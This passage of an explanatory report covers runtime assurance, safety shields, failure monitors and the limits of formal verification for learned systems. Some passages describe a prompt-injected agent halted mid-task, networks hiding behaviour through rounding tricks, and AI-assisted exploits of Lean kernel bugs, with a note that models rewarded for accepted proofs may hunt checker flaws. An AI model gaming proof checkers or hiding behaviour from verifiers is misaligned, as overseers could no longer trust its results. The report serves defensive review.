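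*Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems* (2024) defines resilience differently, as the largest disturbance a system can take while still meeting its specification, which is closer to robustness. A robot that is resilient in this sense to a 20% drop in voltage might take an hour to recover from a 25% drop, so a reviewer needs to know which definition a supplier has used.

### A learned controller with a simple backup

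The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, lets engineers use a controller they can't verify. This kind of design is also called runtime assurance. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a safe controller when the situation becomes dangerous.

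The safe controller doesn't have to do the same job. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, it only needs a simple, verified way to maintain or recover safety. A neural network might drive a car across a city, while the fallback can only stop it. Engineers then have three claims to establish, none of which requires a proof about the network:

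| Claim | Possible evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The fallback is safe from every state in which it may take over | A proof about the simple controller and the vehicle's physics | A wet road gives less braking than the model assumes |
| The switch happens in time | An upper limit on every delay from sensor to brakes | Another program holds up the monitor |
| The monitor sees the right state | Sensor analysis and tests | The sensor misses a low obstacle |

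Timing is a particular problem for neural networks because the hardware and software that run them are optimized for average speed and can occasionally be slow. Nesti and colleagues therefore put the network and the safety functions in separate domains on one computer, with software between them that limits interference. If the network misses a deadline or an attacker takes over its domain, the monitor can still switch to the safe controller. They tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover.

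The monitor has to act before the system breaks a rule. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, give the example of an aircraft that is still at the minimum safe distance from its leader but closing too fast to avoid a collision. The monitor has to keep the system in states from which the fallback can still recover, and these are only some of the states that are currently safe.

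The proof is then by induction. The system starts in a recoverable state. The monitor allows the learned controller's action only if it leads to another recoverable state. Otherwise, the monitor uses the fallback's action, which also leads to a recoverable state. So the system never leaves the recoverable states.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Synergistic Simplex*: every action their system selects meets the safety constraints at that moment. But they explicitly require only the fallback's action to lead to another recoverable state. Engineers who use the theorem should add the same condition to the learned controller's constraints. Otherwise, a car could take a series of permitted steps to a place where the fallback no longer works.

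### Braking in time

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its brakes respond 0.5 seconds after the monitor switches to the fallback and then slow it at 5 m/s². The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before the brakes act and 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m while they slow it, so the monitor must switch while the obstacle is at least 50 m away.

Now suppose perception first reports the obstacle at 40 m. The monitor switches at once and the fallback brakes exactly as the engineers proved it would. After the delay, 30 m remain, and the car hits the obstacle at

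√(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 m/s

or 36 km/h. The proof is intact, since the car would have stopped within 50 m. Its assumption, that perception reports every obstacle at 50 m or more, has failed.

Engineers can instead start from the distance at which perception is sure to work and calculate a speed limit. If that distance is 40 m, the highest safe speed solves 0.5v + v²/10 = 40, which gives about 17.7 m/s. Perception Simplex, the design that Bansal and colleagues extend, sets its limit in this way. It detects obstacles with a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm, and it guarantees detection if an obstacle's height y and distance x satisfy

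y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of 0.01 for k and 0.1 m for b, the guarantee covers a standing adult 1.7 m tall at up to 160 m. For a person lying in the road, 0.3 m high, it covers only the last 20 m, and the safe speed drops to about 11.9 m/s. Whoever chooses the lowest height that the speed limit must allow for therefore decides whether the proof protects someone who has collapsed.

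The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover a child who runs into the road. The scanner in Bansal and colleagues' main simulation took two measurements a second. A car at 20 m/s travels 10 m between measurements, so the obstacle must be detectable at 60 m unless the half-second delay already includes that wait.

### The price of caution

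A fallback that takes over too readily can make a system useless. Bansal and colleagues tested this in simulation by making a learned driver ignore a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unprotected driver hit it in all ten runs, while the safety layer prevented every collision. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no design hit it, but Perception Simplex finished only one run in ten because it kept braking for an obstacle that wasn't in the way.

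The new design lets the safety layer use the learned driving model's lane detection, and the car finished seven in ten runs. In a separate simulation, the safety layer sent the obstacle's position to the planner so it could look for another route before the fallback stopped the car. The car completed 29 of 39 runs.

The improvement comes with a higher crash risk when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lane error alone causes a crash with probability 0.1, a missed obstacle causes one with probability 0.5, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. In Bansal and colleagues' model, the probability of a crash when both fail is then 10% with Perception Simplex, 32.5% with the new design and 55% with no safety layer. They call the extra risk marginal, but its size depends on these probabilities. They also treat the two kinds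 of detection as independent, although both come from one end-to-end network, where a shared fault could affect both.

The monitor must also act earlier when engineers can prove less about the fallback. If the brakes deliver 5 m/s² but the proof establishes only 4, the monitor has to switch at 60 m, 10 m sooner than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots by keeping several verified controllers and calculating, while the robot runs, where each is safe in the current conditions. The design stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

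Hobbs and colleagues prefer a filter, which makes the smallest change to the learned controller's command that keeps the aircraft safe. This interferes less than a full switch, but Jäger and colleagues warn that filters can cause chattering, or rapid changes back and forth. A switching monitor can have a similar problem at its boundary, which a stricter condition for returning control can reduce. For example, a monitor that switches at 50 m of clear road could wait for 60 m before returning control.

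### Results from flight

The system with the best operational record, the US Air Force's Auto GCAS, protects human pilots rather than learned controllers. It predicts an aircraft's path and compares it with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't respond to a warning, the system rolls the aircraft upright, climbs and then returns control.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure over 103 test flights. By the statistical rule for failure-free tests, the failure rate would be below about 0.18%, but only if the tests were a random sample of real emergencies. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in service since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved.

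Learned controllers have flown on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, since late 2022. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, they disconnect the experimental controller, stabilise the aircraft and give control to a human safety pilot. The Air Force had proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when it added machine learning. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the programme included 21 test flights and led to mock dogfights against crewed F-16s, at distances down to 2,000 feet.

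Lockheed Martin reports in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) that an AI agent completed 27 intercepts of a live target over eight flights. Kohler describes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* tests in April 2026 that included stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. The number of intercepts measures how well the agent flew but not how often the fallback had to intervene. The X-62A also has a trained pilot on board as a last resort, but the care robot's user may be the person who needs rescuing.

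### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A car's monitor can compare a distance with a limit, but no single measurement shows that the network in a fall detector or a table-clearing robot is about to make a mistake. Engineers therefore often treat inputs unlike the training data as a warning.

Current detectors are poor at detecting robot failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compared five detectors on π0.5, a network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures they caught and the share of successes they did not flag, ranged from 0.54 to 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. If a detector got 70% of each right and the robot failed at 50 tasks in 1,000, the detector would catch 35 failures but also raise 285 false alarms, so about eight in nine alarms would be false.

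Part of the difficulty is that an input's unfamiliarity doesn't reliably predict failure. The detector may flag a new tablecloth that doesn't affect the robot's performance, and the robot may still drop a cup it has seen many times.

Other monitors look at the robot's behaviour. One in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a check for erratic movement with a vision-language model that judges from video whether the task is progressing. The monitor detected every failure in a box-closing task, with false alarms in 13% of successful runs. When the researchers gave the language model only a single image, it tended to report a failure whenever the time limit had passed.

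An alarm can also come too late. *RESCUE* (2026) compared alarms with the last moment at which stepping in could still have saved the task. Every real monitor raised its alarm after that moment in more than half of the runs where the comparison was possible. The paper cautions that a late alarm doesn't by itself prove that the monitor was slow, because the chance to recover often ended early. One monitor set for a 5% false alarm rate had an actual rate of 26.5%.

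*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) aims to limit false alarms by letting the monitor learn after deployment. In simulation, the false alarm rate stayed between 8.2% and 8.9% in most conditions but rose to between 19% and 37% when several conditions changed together. In one test, the monitor flagged 94.1% of failures when it adjusted its threshold only after successful runs, but 29.4% when it adjusted after every run, because it began to classify failures as normal. A monitor that keeps changing is also harder to certify.

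False alarms are a safety problem as well as a nuisance, because they might lead the family to switch off the monitor. A robot that successfully completes 40 tasks a day would stop without reason about three times a day at a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and ten or eleven times at 26.5%. Auto GCAS allows for this risk in its priorities, which Shapiro lists in order as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions".

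### Shielding an agent while it learns

A robot that learns by trial and error needs protection before it has learned what is dangerous. A shield checks each action the robot proposes and blocks those that could lead to a rule violation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) for this idea.

In each state s, the shield allows a set of actions ∇(s). *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the shield so that an action in this set goes ahead unchanged. If the agent proposes any other action, it must take an allowed one instead, such as the one it rates highest.

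To work out which actions are allowed, engineers need a model of what each action may cause. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the shield once, before training, and then uses it to block unsafe actions at every step. In one of its test worlds, an opponent chases the agent, and the shield accounts for the worst moves the opponent could make.

A shield can also allow actions that carry a small risk. Suppose a care robot is learning to carry a tray past a staircase, and each step onto a wet tile has a 5% chance of ending in a fall, even if the robot moves away at once. A limit of 1% would block the step, and a limit of 10% would allow it. If the 10% limit applies to each action separately, the robot could take 20 such steps and have a 64% chance of falling. A reviewer should check whether the stated risk covers one action or the whole task.

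A shield's guarantee also depends on its model of the system. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that shields often need a model of how the system behaves, a known set of safe states or an outside supervisor. The adaptive method builds its model from the agent's experience, but the agent then has to explore to find out what is dangerous, which conflicts with keeping it safe. The survey suggests removing the shield gradually as the agent learns. Removing it all at once would be risky, because an agent that always had a shield may never have learned to avoid hazards itself.

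### When stopping is not safe

Most of these designs can fall back on an action that is nearly always acceptable, such as braking or climbing, but medical advice has no such default. If the care robot's user asks at two in the morning whether to take a heart tablet she forgot, a robot that answers "ask your doctor" is in effect telling her to wait until the surgery opens. Waiting is right for some tablets but could harm her with others.

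A language-model agent halfway through a task has a similar problem. Suppose it is moving a hospital appointment from Tuesday to Thursday. It cancels the Tuesday appointment, and then a monitor stops it because a web page contained a suspicious instruction, leaving the user with no appointment. The agent may be unable to undo the cancellation if somebody else has taken the slot, and continuing may mean obeying an attacker.

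*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes checking whether the car could still complete its journey after a command, making its remaining stops, avoiding forbidden areas and staying within its remaining budget. Earlier designs mostly checked for immediate dangers such as a collision. An engineer could apply the same idea to the appointment by requiring the agent to book Thursday before it cancels Tuesday. The agent could then stop at any point and leave the user with at least one appointment. Some steps, such as sending her medical notes to a stranger, cannot be undone, so the monitor has to check them before the agent acts.

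*GURU* (2026) applies the Simplex pattern to a hierarchy of learned agents for engineering and operations. The agents propose solutions, conventional software validated by engineers serves as the fallback, and a rules engine decides between them. This works for problems such as calculating an orbit, where validated software exists. Most medical questions have no such software, but some parts of them can be handled this way. For example, a simple program could compare any dose in the robot's answer with the user's prescription and, if they differ, show her the prescription instead. It would not catch an answer that contains no dose, such as "yes, carry on".

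For everything else, the fallback is usually a person, and the specification then includes that person's response time. If the robot refers the heart tablet question to a night nurse, the care provider could set α at ten minutes, make unannounced calls at night and count how often a nurse answers in time.

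## Where formal verification falls short for learned systems

A proof about a learned system depends on a specification, a description of the environment, a model of the network and a program that checks the reasoning. If any of these is wrong, the system can harm someone even though its proof succeeded.

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) describe verification much as Wing later did. A verifier takes a system S, an environment E and a property Φ, and determines whether S satisfies Φ in E. They list five challenges that AI poses for this procedure and propose a principle for addressing each one.

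| Challenge | Why AI makes it harder | Proposed principle |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Nobody can list everything that matters in rush-hour traffic | State assumptions that the system can monitor, and gather data to learn the rest |
| Writing the specification | Tasks such as recognising people have no exact definition | Specify the behaviour of the whole system, and use scores as well as yes-or-no properties |
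| Modelling a system that learns | A network has many parameters and may change with new data | Use simpler abstractions, and have the learner explain its predictions |
| Computing the answer | Systems combine continuous motion, probability and human behaviour | Use randomised and quantitative methods to generate data, test and verify |
| Designing a correct system | No theory covers combinations of learned and ordinary components | Use the specification in training, and combine proofs before release with checks in use |

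Computation has improved most since 2017. Collision-avoidance proofs that once took up to several days now take less than two minutes. Progress on specifications has been much slower.

### Writing down "pedestrian" and "harmful"

Seshia and colleagues ask how to specify the part of a self-driving car that tells people from other objects. "An upright human figure" leaves out someone in a wheelchair and a child crouching to pick up a ball, but includes a person pictured on a bus-stop poster. In practice, developers define "pedestrian" by labelling thousands of pictures, so a robustness proof covers only images close to those pictures.

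Seshia and colleagues suggest avoiding the need for a formal definition of a pedestrian by specifying how the whole car should behave. The rule "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" doesn't mention pedestrians, and engineers can express it in terms of distance and speed. However, a car that obeys this rule has to stop for a plastic bag as well as for a child. If the engineers want it to drive over the bag, they need to distinguish the two, which requires the kind of definition they were trying to avoid.

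"Harmful answer" is even harder to specify, because no instrument measures the harm in a sentence. Knowing the lethal dose of a painkiller can help a carer decide which cupboard to lock, but it could endanger a user in despair. A specification of the whole system would have to describe the reader and what she is likely to do next. Engineers can still specify parts of the problem, for example by requiring any dose in an answer to match the user's prescription, as long as they don't present this as a complete specification.

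Even tasks with exact definitions cause trouble. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, studied CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. Each problem has a description in English and a formal specification that a person wrote in Lean. The researchers asked AI agents to write their own specification from the description and then prove it equivalent to the human one. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, counting a success in any of up to three rounds:

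| Problems | Claude's specification arguably valid | Proved equivalent to the human one |
|---|---|---|
| All 161 | 159 (98.8%) | 67 (41.6%) |
| The 80 with a sound human specification | 78 (97.5%) | 65 (81.3%) |

The two columns measure different things. The agents judged whether a specification was valid, and the researchers inspected Claude's work for evident errors. Equivalence required a proof that Lean accepted. Comparing 98.8% directly with 81.3% would be misleading because the first figure covers all the problems and the second covers only half.

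Most of the difference in the first row comes from mistakes in the human specifications. The audit found 80 of these specifications arguably wrong, and CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. The difference in the second row comes from 13 problems whose descriptions have more than one defensible reading. For example, if a function should return the largest number in a list, one specification might require an error for an empty list while another leaves that case open. The researchers tried to solve this by asking Claude for every reasonable reading of 105 problems, but only 15 of its 290 candidates matched the human version.

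These problems are much simpler than fairness or dignity, yet people got about half of the specifications wrong. A team certifying a medical device would probably take more care than benchmark developers, but the result is a good reason not to accept a specification just because an expert wrote it.

A reviewer can look for gaps by trying to satisfy the specification with a useless system. For example, a program meant to sort lists can satisfy "the output is in ascending order" by always returning an empty list, and a robot can satisfy "never drop a tray" by never picking one up. The reviewer can also put deliberate mistakes into a working program and see whether the specification rules them out. Neither check is conclusive. Sosso and colleagues report that earlier automated tests of CLEVER's specifications flagged only 18 problems as defective.

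### Environments that don't match the proof

Engineers usually handle an uncertain environment by modeling it as able to do more than it really can. If the system is safe in that model, it is also safe in the real environment. This works well for a device driver, which interacts with the rest of the computer in a few defined ways. Seshia and colleagues warn that for a car in traffic, this approach can produce so many false counterexamples that verification becomes useless.

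Suppose the model allows anyone on the pavement to step into the road one metre in front of the car. With the brakes from the earlier example, which respond after half a second and then slow the car at 5 m/s², the highest safe speed solves 0.5v + v²/10 = 1, which gives about 1.5 m/s, or walking pace. A car proven safe under this model would protect pedestrians very well, but it would be too slow to sell.

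The engineers could add an assumption that people stay on the pavement when a car is close. The car could then drive faster, but by the time it detected someone stepping off, it might be too late to stop. Seshia and colleagues want assumptions that a system can check efficiently while it runs and that anyone sharing control can understand. "Nobody is within two metres of the kerb" is a better assumption because the car can check it from a distance and slow down if it is false.

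When parts of the environment have to be learned from data, the proof should account for the uncertainty in that data. Suppose 90 of 100 observed drivers gave way at a junction. The true rate could plausibly be from about 84% to 96%. If a collision can happen only when the other driver fails to give way, the proof should use 16%, not 10%, as the upper limit on the probability of a collision. Even this limit applies only to drivers like those observed. Seshia and colleagues built some of their models from experiments in driving simulators, where people may take risks they would avoid on a real road.

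A change in the mix of conditions can also make an accurate statistical result useless. Suppose a fall detector misses 0.1% of falls in good light and 5% in the dark, and 1% of the falls in its trial happened in the dark. Its overall miss rate in the trial would be about 0.15%. If a care company then installed the same detector in homes where 40% of falls happen in the dark, its miss rate would be about 2.1%, nearly 14 times as high.

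Engineers can reduce this problem by establishing a separate limit for each condition. If the detector misses at most 5% of falls in the worst condition, it misses at most 5% in any mixture of the conditions tested. This guarantee is weaker, but it still holds if the robot is used in darker homes. It doesn't cover a condition that nobody tested, such as a user who falls behind a glass door. A reviewer can compare the robot's first few months of records with the trial data to check for new conditions.

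### When the network changes

A proof about a network covers one set of weights, and retraining or fine-tuning changes them. The small network with two light sensors, which computed y = h₁ + h₂, had a proved maximum output of 1, below its limit of 1.5. If further training changed the formula to y = 1.6h₁ + h₂, the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 would produce 1.6, above the limit.

A proof that covers a range of weights can still hold after some updates to the network. Only one of h₁ and h₂ can be positive at a time, and neither exceeds 1, so the small network stays within its limit as long as both output weights are between 0 and 1.5. Engineers could therefore change those weights within that range without a new proof. Ladner and colleagues report that the newest version of NNV, one of the verification tools in the 2026 competition, can analyse changes to a network's weights as well as its inputs.

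Fine-tuning may change every weight at once, so developers must either show that the new weights stay within the range an existing proof covers or repeat the proof. Seshia and colleagues suggest that verification may have to continue at runtime for systems that keep learning. A reviewer can detect an outdated proof by comparing the fingerprint of the weights in the proof record with that of the weights in the installed product.

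### The network on the chip

Sometimes engineers have to alter a network before they can verify it. One group of networks in the 2026 competition comes from databases, where a learned index predicts where a record is stored. The original design uses several networks in a tree, and the first network's prediction determines which one runs next. Verification tools either couldn't handle this switch or handled it with difficulty, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network to replace the tree. A proof about the replacement doesn't apply to a database that uses the original tree.

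A proof can also rely on an approximation of the environment. In a benchmark on the stability of a small drone, a neural network approximates the drone's physics because the exact equations contain functions that are harder to verify. The proof shows that the controller keeps the approximated system stable. To apply the result to a real drone, engineers would also need to bound the difference between the approximation and the drone's actual physics.

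Rounding causes a less obvious mismatch. Many verification methods assume exact real numbers, but the common 32-bit format can represent only every second whole number just above 16,777,216. Suppose part of a network computes

y = (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

and raises an alarm if y is greater than 0.5. In exact arithmetic, y always equals x, so an input of 1 raises the alarm. On 32-bit hardware, x + 16,777,216 rounds back down to 16,777,216, y becomes 0, and there is no alarm. If the chip did the subtraction first, it would get the right answer. Graphics processors often choose the order of additions for speed, so the same network can behave differently on two machines.

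Published attacks on verified networks exploit this in two main ways. Some attackers look for a picture so close to the boundary between two answers that rounding changes the decision, even though a verifier has proved that it would not change. Others design the network themselves and include very large numbers, like the one in the example, to hide behaviour that appears on the device but not in the verifier's calculation. The second kind of attack is more worrying for a company that buys networks from a supplier, because the attacker can choose which inputs trigger the hidden behaviour.

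Engineers can guard against accidental rounding errors by proving that the winning score leads by more than the error could remove. If rounding can change each score by at most 0.0001, a proved lead of more than 0.0002 is enough. A tool can also round the lower end of every range down and the upper end up, so that the true value always stays inside. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on ordinary processors, but they don't make the same claim for graphics processors.

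Rounding also affects counterexamples. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated a task's constraints by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose a property covers inputs up to 1, and a tool submits an input of 1.00005 that produces a forbidden output. Because that input is outside the range, another tool could correctly prove the property, and the organisers could count both contradictory answers as right.

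For 2026, Ladner and colleagues made the check stricter. The input must now meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network themselves with a fixed version of the software. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts as correct and can refute another tool's proof. If the output is only within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers can't use the result to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. They acknowledge that their own run also involves rounding, so the verdict on a very close case can depend on the computer.

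A reviewer should ask which number format, software version and processor the proof assumes, and whether the product uses the same ones. If any differ, she can ask for the smallest margin the proof guarantees and compare it with the largest possible rounding error.

### Errors in the tools that check proofs

Verifiers contain bugs like any other software. One competition entrant, Agate, had a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. The competition's old specification language had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. The new version has a formal grammar.

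Some tools also use words such as "verified" for weaker results. SobolBox runs a network on many chosen inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if none of them breaks it. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. Someone who saw only the tool's output could not tell that it hadn't produced a proof.

Running ordinary test inputs through a network can expose many verifier bugs with little computation. If any part of the network takes a value outside the range that the tool calculated for it, the tool has made a mistake. ACT, another competition entrant, includes a check of this kind, and a reviewer could do the same with a few thousand inputs, though passing wouldn't prove that the tool is sound.

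Proof assistants such as Lean aim for greater reliability by accepting a proof only if a small program called the kernel accepts every step, no matter how large or strange the proof is or who wrote it. This makes the kernel the most important program to get right. In July 2026, people found two faults in Lean's kernel within a week.

Patrick Hulin found the first of these faults with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026), a malicious program running alongside the kernel could make it accept a proof of anything. Such a program already had simpler ways to cheat, and the fault didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

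The second fault was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof three days later to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows, and the developers produced a fix within an hour of his report.

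The primary report, the release note for Lean 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026), explains that the kernel had skipped part of its checks for an unusual kind of data type. The bug could be exploited even with comparator. Nanoda, an independently written checker, lacked this bug but had another, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. Openwall (2026) reports that the published disproof had passed both checkers.

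A second checker therefore protects less than it seems to. If honest mistakes slipped past each of two independent checkers once in a million times, they would slip past both only once in a trillion. That calculation doesn't apply to someone who searches each checker for a bug and combines what she finds. It may not apply to an AI model either, if its training rewards it for getting proofs accepted. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, said that "this is going to keep happening" because AI models are so good at finding these bugs.

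The false proof that Trail of Bits reported in September used a different weakness, in a function that splits strings of text. The kernel was sound in that case, but the user still saw Lean mark a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct.

These faults don't make proof assistants unreliable for ordinary work. They involved odd definitions or hostile code, and a proof written in good faith is unlikely to depend on one. A reviewer can recheck an important proof with corrected versions of Lean and Nanoda. She should also be suspicious of a surprisingly short proof that settles a problem experts have failed to solve.

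### How far the proofs are from a language model

The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters. Llama 4 Maverick, the language model Anthropic used to test FlashProve, has 400 billion, about 2,900 times as many. Maverick is more than five million times the size of the larger of the competition's two vision transformers, which has about 76,000 parameters.

The transformer proofs also show only that a classifier's answer stays the same when no pixel of a small picture changes by more than 1/255. The networks were kept shallow and used a simpler operation in place of the usual layer normalisation. A local robustness proof for a picture has no obvious equivalent for a conversation, where changing one word can reverse the meaning.

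Transformers are difficult partly because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. A ReLU unit becomes a straight line once a tool knows whether it is on or off, but a product remains curved however small the pieces. Suppose a tool has to prove that x(1 − x) never exceeds 0.3 for x between 0 and 1. The true maximum is 0.25. If the tool tracks only the range of each factor, it gets these upper bounds:

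| Equal pieces | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.28125 |

The verifier needs 16 pieces to prove the property for a single input. Splitting ten inputs equally finely and checking every combination would take about 1.1 trillion. Better tools can handle the small transformers because they use tighter bounds and split only where necessary, but a large model has far more products to handle.

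Verifying a certificate can be easier than verifying a system directly. Suppose a controller halves the distance x from a target at every step. The function V(x) = x² then falls to a quarter of its value each time, which proves that the system always moves towards the target. This kind of certificate is called a Lyapunov function. Finding one for a complicated system may be very hard, but engineers can train a neural network to act as V and then check that its output always decreases as the system runs.

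This approach is promising for control systems, although the examples are still small. The competition's networks for certifying neural controllers have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, and the drone benchmark has only 275. The approach also requires a precise target. A drone can have one, such as hovering at a given point, but engineers have no similar function that decreases whenever a chatbot gives better advice.

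People sometimes hide the difference in scale by verifying a small component and then describing the entire product as verified. A reviewer can ask how many parameters the verified component has, how many proofs the team attempted and how many it left unfinished. If a supplier claims to have verified a large language model, the reviewer should ask exactly which property the claim covers before asking about the method.

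### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope for much broader guarantees. In May 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

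The guarantee can involve probability, because nobody can promise that nothing will ever go wrong. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome in comparison with doing nothing. One way to write this is

P(harm | the AI acts) − P(harm | nobody acts) ≤ 0.001

For a system that balances an electricity grid, "harm" might mean a blackout lasting more than an hour. A storm could cause such a blackout whether or not the AI acts, so it makes sense to compare the probability of a blackout in each case. But both probabilities come from the world model, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the model of storms, power lines and demand.

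In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that the models that formal verification needs won't exist for many of the threats that concern people most. Physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of symbolic rules that a prover could use. Even with complete rules, it would be very difficult to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive a strong guarantee. For example, proving that a new molecule is harmless to people would require the rules of human biology and the condition of each person who might encounter it.

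Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says some proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology and points out that scientists still don't know what much of our RNA does. He supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. A narrow system with a proof would also have trouble competing with more capable general-purpose AI.

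Supporters of guaranteed safe AI accept many of the practical difficulties but argue that the limited use of formal methods so far is a poor guide to the future, because AI will make attackers more powerful and will also become much better at mathematics. They expect AI to write specifications, proofs and verified software far more cheaply than people can.

They were right about the proofs, but that doesn't answer Dickson's objection. A better theorem prover can derive more consequences from a model of the body, but it can't supply biological facts that nobody has measured. A stronger answer is that a world model doesn't need to be complete if it includes everything that might happen. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes this as one aim of the research the agency supports. But as the walking-pace car shows, allowing for every possibility may rule out every useful action.

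The critics' case is much stronger for biology than for infrastructure. Engineers designed the electricity grid, know most of its components and can measure the current in its lines, so they can make a cautious model that still leaves room for useful actions. But nobody designed the human body, and a model that allowed for every possible reaction to a drug would rule out giving any drug to anyone.

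### What the UK programme did next

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the most ambitious attempt to put these ideas into practice, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against a specification.

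ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained why the agency had dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple concluded that commercial models would probably gain most of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he was more likely than not to reject every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into mathematical tools.

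The agency later cancelled a second round of funding for applications that control physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that the programme had assumed companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that progress in AI had disproved this. A gatekeeper offers much less protection if people can use the same AI without it. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. In her May 2026 thesis, she aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

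Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. There is some precedent in HACMS, an earlier US programme whose verified software ran on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and withstood sustained attacks by testers. ARIA's 2026 funding call includes money for some teams to build verified components and for others to attack them.

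ARIA gives speed and politics as its reasons for the change, not the failure of world models, so the programme hasn't conceded Dickson's argument. But its new focus is on software, where complete rules do exist. Ammann still hopes to move to energy, medical devices and scientific models later. For subjects such as climate and epidemiology, she suggests verification may have to show that a model is consistent, since nobody can prove it correct. A consistent model can still be wrong about the world, so this is a much more modest aim than guaranteeing safety.

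The programme runs until the end of 2027. Some of its theory projects have finished, and others are still active. Radu Calinescu, whose team wrote the rules for the ALMI care robot, leads one of the active projects, on modelling uncertain systems. It is too early to say whether the tools will work outside cybersecurity.

### What cheap proofs change

AI has made proofs much easier to write. Mereja, a news site, reports Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, producing about 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. For small programs, Sosso and colleagues found that the best agents could complete the CLEVER benchmark's entire process for 59 of 161 problems, compared with one in the developers' first tests. Among problems without faulty specifications or other defects, the best success rate was 96.2%.

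Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formal verification moves the difficulty elsewhere. A proof checker can confirm a billion lines of proof without human help, but people still have to review the definitions, the model of the machine and the checker itself. They can't easily do this by looking at the result. A tester who finds a bug can show the input that causes it, but a proof is a claim about every possible input, and one bad definition can make it worthless.

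Keles estimates that AI may have increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold. When proofs took specialists years, other researchers examined the specifications closely and built systems on the results. Even then, people found bugs. There aren't enough reviewers to examine specifications this closely for a thousand times as many projects. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties of which system they have proved.

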